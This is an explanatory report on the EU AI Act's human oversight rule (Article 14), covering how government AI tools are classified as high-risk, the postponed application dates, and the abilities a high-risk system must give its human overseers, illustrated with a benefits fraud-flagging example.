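# Human oversight under the EU AI Act and AI-assisted analysis in government

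## What is the AI Act's human oversight rule, and when does it apply?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its provisions apply in stages, some not until 2028 or later. Its human oversight rule, Article 14, requires that people be able to oversee a "high-risk" AI system effectively for as long as it is in use. Many high-risk uses are government tasks, such as deciding who gets a benefit or examining asylum applications. Whether the rule applies to a particular official depends mostly on what the AI system is for and, for the next few years, on when that kind of system first came onto the market.

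### The risk tiers

The Act has four tiers of risk, according to *AI Act*, an overview page from the European Commission, the EU executive body that proposed the law in 2021. The top tier consists of nine banned practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet. High-risk systems, the second tier, are lawful, but the organisations that make and use them must meet strict requirements, including human oversight. The third tier carries only transparency duties, such as disclosing that a chatbot is an AI or labelling a deepfake.

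Everything else falls into the lowest tier. The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025) labels this tier "not regulated", which is roughly right, although organisations that use AI systems of any tier must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. The Commission says most AI systems pose limited or no risk. A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, and places duties on the companies that provide them.

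The Act assigns risk tiers based on the system and its purpose, not the organisation that uses it. A government office can use both a high-risk tool to score benefit claims and a lowest-tier tool to transcribe staff meetings.

### Two routes into the high-risk tier

Some AI systems are high-risk because of product safety law. Annex I of the Act lists EU laws on products such as toys and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. In 2026 the EU narrowed what counts as a safety component, excluding functions that only add convenience or efficiency unless their failure would endanger people or property. AI used for analytical work in a government office seldom meets these conditions.

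The other route is Annex III, an exhaustive list of stand-alone uses. As the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* shows, it has eight headings:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- essential private and public services, including benefits
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

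Most entries under these headings concern what happens to a "natural person", the legal term for a human being rather than a company or institution. Under the benefits entry, for example, a system is high-risk if a public authority is to use it to evaluate whether someone is eligible for essential public assistance. Annex III has its own tests and exemption, which decide most of the hard cases in government.

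### Provider and deployer

The Act divides its duties between two main roles, provider and deployer, both defined in the European Commission's text of *Article 3*. Suppose a social affairs ministry buys a tool that scores benefit applications for the risk of error or fraud. The software company that developed the tool and sells it under its own name is the provider. The ministry is the deployer because it uses the tool under its own authority. The caseworker who reads the scores is neither, although the ministry may assign that caseworker to oversee the tool.

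Now suppose the ministry hires a contractor to build the tool instead of buying one, and rolls it out under the ministry's own name. The ministry is then the provider, because the definition includes a public authority that has a system developed and puts it into service, and "putting into service" includes supply for one's own use. The ministry is also still the deployer, so it has both sets of duties, which a government that builds its own tools could easily miss.

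The provider also influences how a system is classified. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider sets out in the instructions for use, the sales material and the technical documentation. A ministry that buys a tool therefore inherits the purpose its provider defined.

### What Article 14 is for

Human oversight under Article 14 aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14* covers risks from both normal use and foreseeable misuse, and emphasises those that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. Article 14 does not aim to ensure good policy or sound economics. A growth forecast that is wrong by two percentage points may misdirect a budget, but that alone is not the kind of harm it addresses.

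Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it, either by building oversight measures into the product or by identifying measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out. The deployer's own duties come mainly from Article 26. The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a ministry buys a tool with excellent controls but assigns oversight to an untrained temporary worker, the ministry has broken Article 26, even though the provider may have fully complied with Article 14.

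### Three cases of AI-assisted analysis

In AI-assisted analysis, officials use AI to forecast, classify, summarise, assess or draft, and people decide what to do with the result.

An AI system in a benefits office might flag applications that show signs of irregularity, after which a caseworker investigates each flagged claim and decides whether it is fraudulent. In its examples under *Essential Services*, the European Commission classes almost exactly this tool as high-risk, even though a human makes the final decision. It reasons that the flag determines whether an application faces further scrutiny, delay, suspension or possible refusal.

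Economists at a central bank use a machine-learning model to look for signs of stress across the banking system, and they write a report on what they find. Annex III does not list this work. The nearest entry covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of individuals, and the Commission excludes from it even the monitoring of existing loans for internal prudential purposes.

In the third case, an official in a housing ministry uses a language model to summarise the research on rent control and draft a brief with options for the minister. Annex III has no entry for this either, although the brief could affect far more people than any single benefits decision.

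All three officials are exposed to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output more than its reliability warrants. Article 14 names this bias, particularly for systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions. That description fits the central bank's model and the housing ministry's chatbot about as well as it fits the caseworker's flagging tool. But on a plain reading of Annex III, only the flagging tool has to meet Article 14.

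### When the rules start to apply

As of December 2026, no AI system has to comply with Article 14. The rules for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the start dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The *Article 14* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same dates for the oversight rule. Article 26 is also postponed to these dates.

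The calendar below draws on the amended law, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which runs to 2028, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), which adds the 2030 dates.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
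| 2 August 2026 | Most of the rest of the Act, including transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking of synthetic content by generative systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses, including Articles 14 and 26 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for Annex I products |
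| 2 August 2030 | End of the grace period for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |
| 31 December 2030 | End of the grace period for components of the large-scale EU IT systems in Annex X |

The EU adopted the Omnibus on 29 June 2026, when the Council of member states' governments took its decision. Parliament had adopted its position on 16 June, and the presidents of both institutions signed the law on 8 July, according to the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. The law firm Cooley also gives 29 June as the adoption date. The European Parliament's research note gives 29 May, which cannot be right because Parliament had not yet voted. The record of that vote, the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), also dates it to June.

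### Why the EU postponed the high-risk rules

The harmonised standards that support the Act were not ready on time. These are technical documents that turn a broad legal requirement into something an engineer can check. If a provider follows such a standard, its system is presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's note, the Commission requested the standards from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The two bodies missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025.

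When the European Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, it cited missing standards and guidance, as well as national governments' delays in designating the authorities that would enforce the rules and the bodies that would assess systems. EU lawmakers repeated these reasons in the recitals of the final text and added that keeping the old date risked a significant rise in compliance costs.

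The Commission had wanted a flexible start. Its slides for a meeting with member states, *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), describe high-risk rules that would begin to apply once the support tools were available, with fixed end dates as a safeguard. The final law has only fixed dates, which makes planning easier but means the rules will start on 2 December 2027 whether or not the standards exist by then. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one harmonised standard, on providers' quality management systems, and were still developing the rest. Providers therefore have no harmonised standard yet that explains in technical terms what effective oversight requires.

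### The 2030 date for public authorities

Article 111(2) of the original Act set a separate date of 2 August 2030 for public authorities, and the Omnibus kept that date. The provision's scope is easy to misread.

Article 111(2) covers high-risk systems that were already on the market or in service when the high-risk rules began to apply. The Act generally applies to these older systems only if their design changes significantly after that date, so a private company could in principle go on using an unchanged system indefinitely. But providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

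If the company first sold the ministry's scoring tool in 2026 and the design stays the same, the company and the ministry have until August 2030 to comply. If the company significantly changes the design in 2029, it must comply fully at that point. The grace period depends on when the first unit of a given type and model reached the market, so a second ministry that buys an unchanged copy in 2029 also has until August 2030. A new tool that first reaches the market in January 2028 gets no grace period.

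The 2030 deadline appears to apply only to older high-risk systems. Cooley lists it as the new deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities in general, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) uses similarly broad wording. The sentence about public authorities is not expressly limited to older systems, but it is in a paragraph about them, and recital 39 of the Omnibus describes that paragraph as a grace period for those systems. Article 113, which sets the start dates, has no exception for the public sector. A ministry that buys a new high-risk tool in 2028 would therefore be taking a real risk by waiting until 2030 to comply.

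### Why classification comes first

These dates matter only for high-risk systems. According to the law firm Arendt, the European Commission was due to provide guidelines on which systems are high-risk by 2 February 2026, but it opened a consultation on drafts only on 19 May and closed it on 23 July. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act with final authority.

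Much of the analysis that governments do with AI is more like the central bank's report or the housing ministry's brief than the caseworker's flag. Article 14 will impose no requirements on that work in 2027, 2028 or 2030, so any duty to check the output must come from elsewhere. An official's legal duties when relying on AI therefore depend first on whether the system is high-risk.

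## When does AI-assisted analysis in government count as high-risk?

AI-assisted analysis in government usually becomes high-risk when the system's provider intends it to assess a particular person in one of the situations listed in Annex III. For example, a system that calculates how often travellers on each route overstay their visas is not high-risk if a border agency uses the figures to plan staffing. Software that applies the same figures to named travellers and flags some of them for extra checks is high-risk.

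The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) is the fullest guide to which systems count as high-risk. It covers the Annex III entries one by one, with examples of systems that fall within an entry, fall outside it, or are exempt.

The guidelines are still a draft, and the May version appears to be current as of early December. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) did not list their adoption in its 24 November roundup of the latest steps in implementing the Act. The privacy-software vendor Secure Privacy reports that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, which may change whether some examples count as high-risk. Even so, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national market surveillance authorities, which will enforce the Act, to follow the guidelines although they are not binding.

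### The test in five questions

Whether a system is high-risk under Annex III comes down to five questions:

1. Is it an AI system? The Act covers software that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or text. A program that only applies rules written by people does not count.
2. Does it serve only military, defence or national security purposes? If so, the Act does not apply to it.
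3. Does its intended purpose include a use listed in Annex III? If not, it is not high-risk by this route.
4. Does it profile people? If a system with a listed use does so, it is always high-risk.
5. Does it meet one of the four conditions in Article 6(3), the exemption known as the filter? If so, the provider may treat it as not high-risk. If not, it is high-risk.

The third question excludes much government analysis from the high-risk category. Annex III lists only a limited set of uses within its eight areas, and the European Commission says that most AI systems in those areas therefore fall outside the high-risk rules. For example, police tools that schedule patrol shifts, detect gunshots or score neighbourhoods for crime risk are not on the list, provided they do not profile individuals.

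The third question is about the provider's intent, and the provider must answer it before the system goes on the market or into service. A system can therefore be high-risk before anyone has used it. Outsourcing does not change the classification, because the entries about public authorities also cover contractors working on their behalf.

Many entries apply only to systems that assess natural persons, so the benefits entry does not cover a tool that checks only companies' claims for reimbursement. It does cover a tool that assesses both people and companies. Sole traders and other self-employed people count as natural persons.

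### Why adding a human reviewer changes nothing

According to the European Commission, an AI tool does not become lower-risk because an official always makes the final decision. Classification depends on the tool's purpose, which a reviewer does not change. If a reviewer were enough to take a tool out of the high-risk tier, any provider could avoid Article 14's oversight requirements by meeting only some of them.

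The Commission also doubts that the final human decision is as independent as it looks. It warns that the output of lie-detection tools at borders may significantly influence an officer's decision through overreliance and automation bias.

Human involvement can still matter at the fifth question. To use the filter, a provider must show that its system does only a limited task, and what people do before and after that task is part of the evidence. But the provider cannot exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

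### The filter

The filter exempts listed systems that do not materially influence a decision, meaning they do not affect its substance and so its outcome. A system needs to meet only one of the four conditions. The examples below come from the European Commission, and all involve a listed use.

| Condition | Meets it | Does not meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Filing visa documents into fixed folders and marking exact duplicates | Ranking documents or labelling them "useful" and "less useful" |
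| Improving the result of completed human work | Correcting the grammar of a finished asylum decision | Adding legal grounds that the official did not state |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them | Comparing completed benefit checks for quality assurance | Proposing outcomes in live cases |
| Preparatory task | Giving a caseworker references to the relevant law and internal guidelines | Recommending an outcome in a specific case |

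The Commission reads all four conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also treats them as the only grounds for exemption, so a provider cannot argue that its system is harmless for some other reason, such as a low error rate. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the filter could be narrower than many providers expect.

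The exemption from high-risk status for AI that improves completed human work is narrow. The European Commission points out that lawmakers chose the word "improve" rather than "review". Software can qualify if it checks an official's decision and flags a contradiction, but not if it offers a substantially different decision, even though a second opinion might catch more mistakes.

The condition on past decisions is less restrictive. It allows the AI to compare a finished assessment with earlier ones, and an official may change the assessment as a result. But the official must first reconsider the evidence behind the original assessment along with the AI's output, and the system must give information about the discrepancy as well as flag it.

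Whether a task is preparatory depends on how close it is to the final decision. A task can qualify if it provides general information that helps an official think about a case, but not if it evaluates the case itself.

Providers decide for themselves whether the filter applies. They must write down the system's purpose, why it is on the list, which condition it meets and why it does not profile anyone, and then register the system in an EU database. A market surveillance authority can re-examine the decision and fine a provider that misclassified a system to get around the rules. The Commission encourages organisations that buy an exempted system to look it up in the database. The check is worth a ministry's time because the exemption also removes the deployer's high-risk duties, including the duty to assign competent overseers.

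### Profiling

An AI system that profiles people cannot use the filter to avoid high-risk classification. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, and the European Commission breaks it into three elements: the processing is automated, it uses personal data, and its purpose is to evaluate something about a person. AI always meets the first element. The third covers evaluations of, for example, someone's health, economic situation, reliability, behaviour or movements.

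Sorting people by age or sex is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve any prediction or judgement about them. A customs tool that assesses a consignment from its container number, route and payment method is not profiling either. Statistics about groups also usually fall outside profiling, but the Commission warns that data with little aggregation can still be personal data. A plausible example is an overstay rate for a route that only two people travelled.

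An AI system can profile someone other than the applicant. The Commission describes a recruitment tool that looks for deviations from past hiring decisions and, in doing so, evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. That is profiling, so the filter is not available. The same reasoning should apply when a benefits office uses AI to audit old decisions. An audit of the decisions alone may pass the filter, but one that also rates the caseworkers would probably fail.

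Profiling prevents a listed system from being exempted, but it generally does not put a system on the list. The main exception is a law enforcement entry that covers profiling by authorities to detect, investigate or prosecute crimes.

### Linked components and AI agents

A provider could try to avoid the high-risk tier by splitting a system into parts that each look harmless. The European Commission therefore assesses linked components as one system if their combined purpose or output materially influences an individual decision.

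It applies this to the overstay rates. One module calculates the rates from historical data and outputs only aggregate statistics, so it is not high-risk. A second module applies the rates to named travellers using fixed rules, and is not AI. Together they flag individuals for extra checks, and the combination is high-risk and cannot use the filter. A ministry that buys the two modules separately and joins them itself might then be the provider of the combination, since it would be putting that system into service.

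The rule extends to AI agents, which carry out series of actions with little supervision. Several agents working together might search a claimant's file, extract dates, look up the law and draft a recommendation. Searching and extracting could each pass the filter alone, but not as parts of a process that ends in a recommendation on the claim.

Each stand-alone tool is classified separately. An asylum office's transcription tool can be exempt even if the office also uses a high-risk tool to check documents. But if a single assistant both transcribes interviews and assesses evidence, the whole assistant is high-risk. Offices that want to keep low-risk functions exempt therefore have a reason to buy them separately, though the current trend is toward all-in-one assistants.

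### Public-sector examples in pairs

In the European Commission's migration examples, whether a system falls on the list of high-risk uses depends on whether its output concerns identifiable people. A system that detects trends, anticipates flows or looks for smuggling networks in aggregate data is not on the list, nor is one that studies past document fraud to decide where to post staff. Both are covered if an authority applies their results to named individuals. The Commission looks at what the system is for, so an analyst can study the same records without triggering the high-risk rules as long as nobody intends to use the results on particular travellers.

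The same distinction applies in policing. Suppose a police authority uses AI to rate the terrorist threat in a district of government buildings as low, moderate or substantial, based on intelligence reports, recent incidents and political developments. This use is not on the high-risk list because the rating applies to everyone in the district and does not single anyone out. The rating could still lead to more armed patrols and more searches of passers-by, but the system does not select whom to search. By contrast, a system that flags people as potential extremists based on their online posts is on the list.

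The benefits examples are harder because every tool in them concerns a particular claimant. The fraud flag that a caseworker investigates is inside. For chatbots, the answer depends on what the caseworker asks:

- A chatbot that answers factual questions, such as the claimant's age, is exempt. It reports existing information without judging eligibility.
- A tool that points the caseworker to relevant legal provisions and guidance, without analysing the case, can also be exempt.
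- A chatbot that answers legal questions about the specific claim is high-risk, even though the caseworker remains responsible for the decision.

The same product is likely to perform both of these functions. A caseworker who asks a chatbot for a claimant's age will naturally go on to ask whether someone of that age qualifies. Unless the provider stops the chatbot from answering the second question, it is hard to describe it as a tool that only looks up facts.

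The Commission's draft also exempts a tool that summarises medical reports for a caseworker deciding on healthcare benefits, because the tool only summarises and the caseworker must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. This is one of the weaker exemptions in the draft. A summary that leaves out a diagnosis can change the outcome just as a bad recommendation can, and people use summaries mainly to avoid reading the whole report. The exemption therefore relies on caseworkers going back to the reports, but once the tool is exempt, the Act's high-risk rules no longer require anyone to make sure they do.

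A related exemption covers software that transcribes and summarises a conversation between a caseworker and a claimant, provided the caseworker was present and can check the summary. This exemption has a firmer basis because the caseworker has an independent memory of what the claimant said, at least for a while.

Other pairs from the draft follow similar lines:

| Outside the list or exempt | High-risk | What makes the difference |
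|---|---|---|
| Neutral summaries of asylum interviews | Summaries that assess credibility or link statements to the legal criteria | Whether the system evaluates the case |
| A search engine that finds judgments for a judge by keyword | A tool that reads the facts of a case and selects the precedents that apply | Whether the system interprets the facts |
| Sending vehicles with unusually long journeys for technical inspection | Using the same number-plate data to flag a named traveller as a migration risk | Whether the output is about the vehicle or the person |
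| Identifying people who need preventive care, without affecting their access to it | Inviting people to a screening after evaluating whether they are eligible | Whether the system evaluates eligibility |

### How far the pattern holds

In most of these examples, analysis is high-risk if it bears on an identifiable person and falls within a listed use. A tax authority's AI that picks out individual taxpayers for routine compliance checks meets the first condition but may not meet the second. The European Commission says the law enforcement entries do not cover administrative work by tax and customs authorities if the checks are not punitive. It also excludes tax remission from the benefits entry because it does not consider remission a benefit or service as such. An AI-selected tax check can therefore fall under lighter rules than an AI-selected benefits check, although the two may feel much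 the same to the person being checked.

A system can be high-risk even if it does not involve an identifiable person. One migration entry covers systems that merely detect people for border control, so satellite software that spots an unknown group near a border and triggers a patrol is high-risk. Not every entry requires a natural person, either. The entry on courts covers tools that help a judge apply the law to a concrete set of facts, and its wording makes no exception for a dispute between two companies.

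According to the Commission, the entry on emergency dispatch covers a tool that helps decide where to position firefighters or flood defences in advance, even though the tool plans for an area rather than a person. The Commission then exempts the tool as preparatory because analysts and a commander evaluate and confirm the priorities. This exemption depends largely on human review, which is hard to reconcile with the warning that a provider cannot exempt a system by adding a human.

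The rule is a good first check for an official classifying a tool, but the wording of the relevant entry determines the classification.

### General-purpose chatbots

A chatbot that can draft a policy brief can usually also assess a benefits claim. Its provider still determines its intended purpose. The European Commission looks at everything the provider publishes about the product, including usage policies and contracts, so one line in the terms of service is not enough to establish that purpose.

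If those materials present the chatbot as suitable for almost anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the chatbot's intended purpose, and the chatbot will be high-risk. This applies particularly when such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A disclaimer does not help if the provider's examples or marketing promote the uses it excludes. For example, a company that sells a chatbot to governments by demonstrating how it processes benefit claims could not rely on small print that forbids this use.

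Taken literally, this means the chatbot that the housing ministry's official uses to summarise research on rent control is a high-risk system unless its provider has excluded high-risk uses. The ministry is deploying the chatbot, so it might have a deployer's duties even though nobody there uses it to assess people. The Commission does not address this situation in its general principles. Imposing those duties would fit poorly with its emphasis on targeted and proportionate rules, so the Commission would do well to settle the question in the final guidelines.

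If the provider has clearly excluded high-risk uses in all its materials, the housing ministry can use its chatbot to summarise research without any high-risk duties. But a benefits office might connect the same chatbot to its claim files and tell caseworkers to ask it who qualifies. Under Article 25(1)(c), someone who changes the intended purpose of a system, expressly including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's obligations. The benefits office would then have to meet the requirements for designing a high-risk system as well as those for using one, even though it may know little about how the chatbot works.

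The position is less clear when one caseworker pastes a claim into the chatbot without being told to. The Act distinguishes a system's intended purpose from its "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and an unauthorised experiment looks more like misuse than a decision by the office to change the purpose. If managers know that half the staff do this every day and let it continue, it is harder to call it misuse. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may clarify when a system's purpose has changed. Until then, a public body would be safer specifying in writing which uses it allows.

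The existing exemptions can raise the same problem. Suppose the provider of the medical summary tool specifies that caseworkers must consult the reports, but an office tells its caseworkers to decide from the summaries alone. A system's intended purpose includes its conditions of use, so the office has arguably changed that purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system.

### National security

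The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of body uses them. But if an intelligence service also investigates crimes, a system it uses for that work can be high-risk, according to the European Commission.

A system that a provider intends for both police and intelligence services is high-risk too. The provider and the police, as deployer, must meet the Act's requirements, but the intelligence service has no deployer duties. If a police analyst and an intelligence analyst used the same software to assess the same suspect, only the police analyst would work under the Act's oversight rules.

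### Analysis that affects millions

The high-risk list is built around individuals, which can seem backwards because errors about groups can harm more people. In one of the European Commission's examples, a system uses data on countries of origin, travel routes and current disease outbreaks to flag an incoming group as a health risk, which triggers testing or quarantine. The list does not cover this system because everyone in the group, such as all the passengers on one flight, gets the same treatment. It would cover the system if it selected particular passengers based on their individual features. Article 14 would therefore apply to a model that wrongly picked out three passengers, but not to a faulty one that sent all 300 into quarantine. A bad forecast of unemployment or housing need could harm far more people than either, although such forecasting is even less like the uses on the list.

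The Commission justifies the limited scope of the high-risk rules mainly by proportionality. Because the rules are expensive to follow, the list covers only a limited set of uses that pose a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and most systems fall outside it. The listed uses also tend to involve people with little power to protect themselves. The Commission notes that benefit claimants often depend on the authority judging them, and that travellers identified by a system at a border may have little time or ability to challenge the result.

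This is a reasonable explanation of why individual decisions came first. A person wrongly flagged for fraud may never learn why the payments stopped, whereas economists and opposition politicians can challenge a published forecast. Requiring every ministry to treat its forecasting models like benefit-scoring tools would also impose large costs on work that is mostly harmless. But proportionality does not show that errors in aggregate analysis do less damage. The argument is also weaker for analysis that nobody outside government sees, such as a confidential brief to a minister, and it hardly applies to the quarantined passengers, who lose their liberty just as an individually selected passenger would.

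The list can also change. The Act provides for a yearly review of Annex III, and the European Commission can add or remove uses and amend the conditions of the filter by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that does not require a new law. If aggregate systems turn out to cause serious harm, the Commission can therefore respond without waiting for lawmakers to amend the Act.

Under Article 7(1), that power covers only new uses that belong to one of the eight existing areas and pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as that of the uses already listed. The quarantine model might qualify, since border control is one of the areas. A central bank's report on the banking system or a brief on rent control does not fit easily into any of them. EU lawmakers would probably have to amend the Act itself to bring that kind of analysis under Article 14.

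## What must a high-risk system let its human overseer do?

A high-risk AI system must let the person overseeing it understand how it performs, disregard or override its output, and stop it. Article 14 of the AI Act sets out these requirements in five paragraphs, which the 2026 amendments did not change. Most of the article concerns how the provider designs the system, because overseers can use only the information and controls they are given.

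Suppose the benefits office's fraud tool compares each claim with tax and household records, scores it from 0 to 100 and flags every claim that scores above 70. The office has assigned caseworkers as overseers, and they investigate each flagged claim. In the past they found an irregularity in 80 of every 100 flagged claims, while the other 20 claimants had done nothing wrong.

### What "effectively" means

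Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The Act does not define "effectively". The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, offers a definition in its TechDispatch report *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), although it disclaims any legal interpretation. The report defines oversight as effective if human involvement has a tangible positive effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. By that definition, oversight would be ineffective if a caseworker opened every flagged file but never caught a wrong flag.

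For the fraud tool, the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights in paragraph 2 are mostly to the 20 innocent claimants. Fraud that the tool misses costs public money, but Article 14 does not address that risk.

Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. A tool that suspends payments by itself therefore needs stronger controls than one that only flags claims. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), gives the most detailed official advice on this point in a non-binding guide for companies. The guide distinguishes "human-in-the-loop" systems, in which a person approves each action before it takes effect, from "human-on-the-loop" systems, which act first and let a person reverse the action later.

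AESIA generally recommends prior approval for high-risk uses, even when there are many cases, because harm to someone's rights can be hard to undo. That makes sense for benefits, since a claimant who loses a flat after a wrongful suspension gains little when an official restores the payments two months later. But AESIA also concedes that approving every action is often impossible at high volumes, and it does not explain how an office should choose when a use is both high-risk and high-volume.

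### Who supplies the safeguards

Paragraph 3 requires the provider to decide, before the system goes on the market or into service, which safeguards to build in and which to leave to the deployer.

The fraud tool's provider might build in a list of reasons for each flag and a button to dismiss the flag. It might leave it to the office to limit how many flags each caseworker handles per day and to have a colleague recheck a sample of confirmed cases. The office can add its own safeguards, but under the wording of paragraph 3 the provider cannot rely on measures it never identified.

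Some safeguards can only come from the provider. An office can change its caseworkers' workload, but it usually cannot work out why a model it bought gave a claim a score of 87.

Paragraph 4 lists five abilities that the system must give its overseers "as appropriate and proportionate", so providers have some room to adapt each one to the system.

### Understanding the system and detecting anomalies

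Overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation. For the fraud tool, the instructions should explain which records it compares, how current those records are and how often its flags are wrong. They should also identify claimants for whom it works less well, who might include seasonal workers with irregular incomes.

To detect anomalies, someone needs a view of the totals in addition to documents. If the tax authority changes its file format and the share of flagged claims doubles overnight, a caseworker who sees one claim at a time may not notice.

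AESIA works through a similar example, a system that proposes how much aid to grant each family. AESIA recommends giving the responsible officials plain-language information on the system's accuracy and on how consistently it treats similar families, and giving technicians the same information in technical form. It says such monitoring interfaces are usually still at an early stage.

### Staying aware of automation bias

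The system must also help overseers stay aware that they may rely too much on its output. The simplest measure is a warning on the screen, but a caseworker who sees the same warning on every claim will probably stop reading it.

AESIA suggests a "forced error" mode, in which the system produces some wrong outputs to test whether people notice. In the aid example, the system proposes an amount that does not fit a family's income and needs. The official should spot the mistake, mark it as wrong and enter the correct range. A version for the fraud tool could flag claims whose records match perfectly and count how many of those flags caseworkers confirm.

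The provider supplies this mode, and the office uses it before launch and in training. AESIA would allow it only in test environments, because planting errors in live cases could cause real errors. But caseworkers who know they are in a test may check more carefully than they would in their ordinary work.

### Interpreting the output

Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly. A fraud score of 90 may only mean that a claim ranks higher than most others, not that it has a 90% chance of being fraudulent. The interface should explain what the score means and list the main reasons for it.

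For this ability, AESIA recommends moving from general to specific detail, adapting the language to the reader and using counterfactuals. A counterfactual states what would have to change for the system to give a different result. The fraud tool might show that a claimant declared €900 in income for March while tax records list €1,400, and that it would not have flagged the claim if the figures had matched. The caseworker then knows to check first why the figures differ, for example, whether the tax record includes a late payment for work done in January.

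Explaining a system's output does not guarantee better oversight. TechDispatch lists as a flawed assumption the belief that transparency and explainable AI improve human oversight. A clear explanation could even make a wrong flag more convincing, so the caseworker also needs access to the underlying records.

### Disregarding, overriding or reversing the output

Overseers must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. The Act does not define these terms, but they plausibly cover different actions. A caseworker might disregard a flag by processing the claim as usual, override it by recording that the claim is in order, or reverse its effects by restarting a suspended payment.

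So the fraud tool needs more than a way to dismiss flags. For example, if a flag also goes to the payments department, dismissing it on the caseworker's screen must cancel it there too.

AESIA says the system should record both the action it proposed and the one the responsible person finally took. A record of the final decision alone would not show whether caseworkers ever disagree with the tool.

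### Intervening and stopping the system

Finally, overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or halt it in a safe state, with a stop button or a similar procedure. Stopping benefits software can do harm if it freezes every claim in the queue, because people who depend on the money go without it. A safer design would stop new flags, clear unreviewed ones and send all claims through the ordinary manual process.

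AESIA recommends having a way to deactivate the system immediately, whatever its level of autonomy, and a continuity plan for restoring the service it supported. Both need preparation, because an office that no longer has enough staff to process claims manually may be reluctant to deactivate the system.

### An interface that fails

A hypothetical version of the fraud tool shows only the number 87 and a button labelled "Confirm". The caseworker cannot interpret the score because the screen shows no reasons for it, and cannot reject it because there is no other button. Nothing on the screen helps the caseworker detect a fault or resist automation bias.

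The provider might answer that the office can reject flags in its own case-management software, which could be enough if the provider identified this measure before selling the tool and the rejection takes effect. The missing reasons are harder to excuse because the office cannot supply them. The caseworker could not use a training manual about how the model works in general to find out why it flagged this claim.

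An interface can also undermine oversight by making it much harder to dismiss a flag than to confirm one. If confirming takes one click and dismissing requires a two-page justification and a manager's approval, caseworkers are formally able to override the tool but have a strong incentive not to. Article 14 does not mention this design, but it is difficult to call oversight effective when agreeing is always easier.

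### Two people for remote biometric identification

Paragraph 5 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people, usually at a distance, by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database. If a system matches a passenger in a railway station to someone on a watch list, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. "Separately" suggests that the second person must examine the match themselves rather than just approve the first person's conclusion.

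EU or national law can exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person check where it considers the check disproportionate. Public authorities are most likely to use the technology in these fields, so national exemptions could remove much of the rule's practical effect. The rest of Article 14 would still apply.

This is the only part of Article 14 that expressly requires a human to confirm an output before anyone acts on it. For the fraud tool, the article requires that caseworkers be able to reject a flag but does not specify how many flags a person must review.

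### Awareness without a measure

The Act sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, no minimum time per case and no maximum workload. This matters most for automation bias, because the Act requires only that the system enable overseers to remain aware of that bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) warn in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that providers may treat this requirement as a duty to post a notice.

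Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a notice is not enough. Because Article 14 requires effective oversight, they say providers should take measures that actually make automation bias less likely. The text supports this reading, because paragraph 4 exists to implement paragraph 1, which contains the word "effectively". But the provider controls only some of the causes of automation bias. It designs the interface and writes the instructions, while the office determines how tired, rushed and well trained its caseworkers are. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that deployers should also have to promote awareness of the bias, as part of their duty to assign competent and well-supported overseers, even though Article 26 does not mention it.

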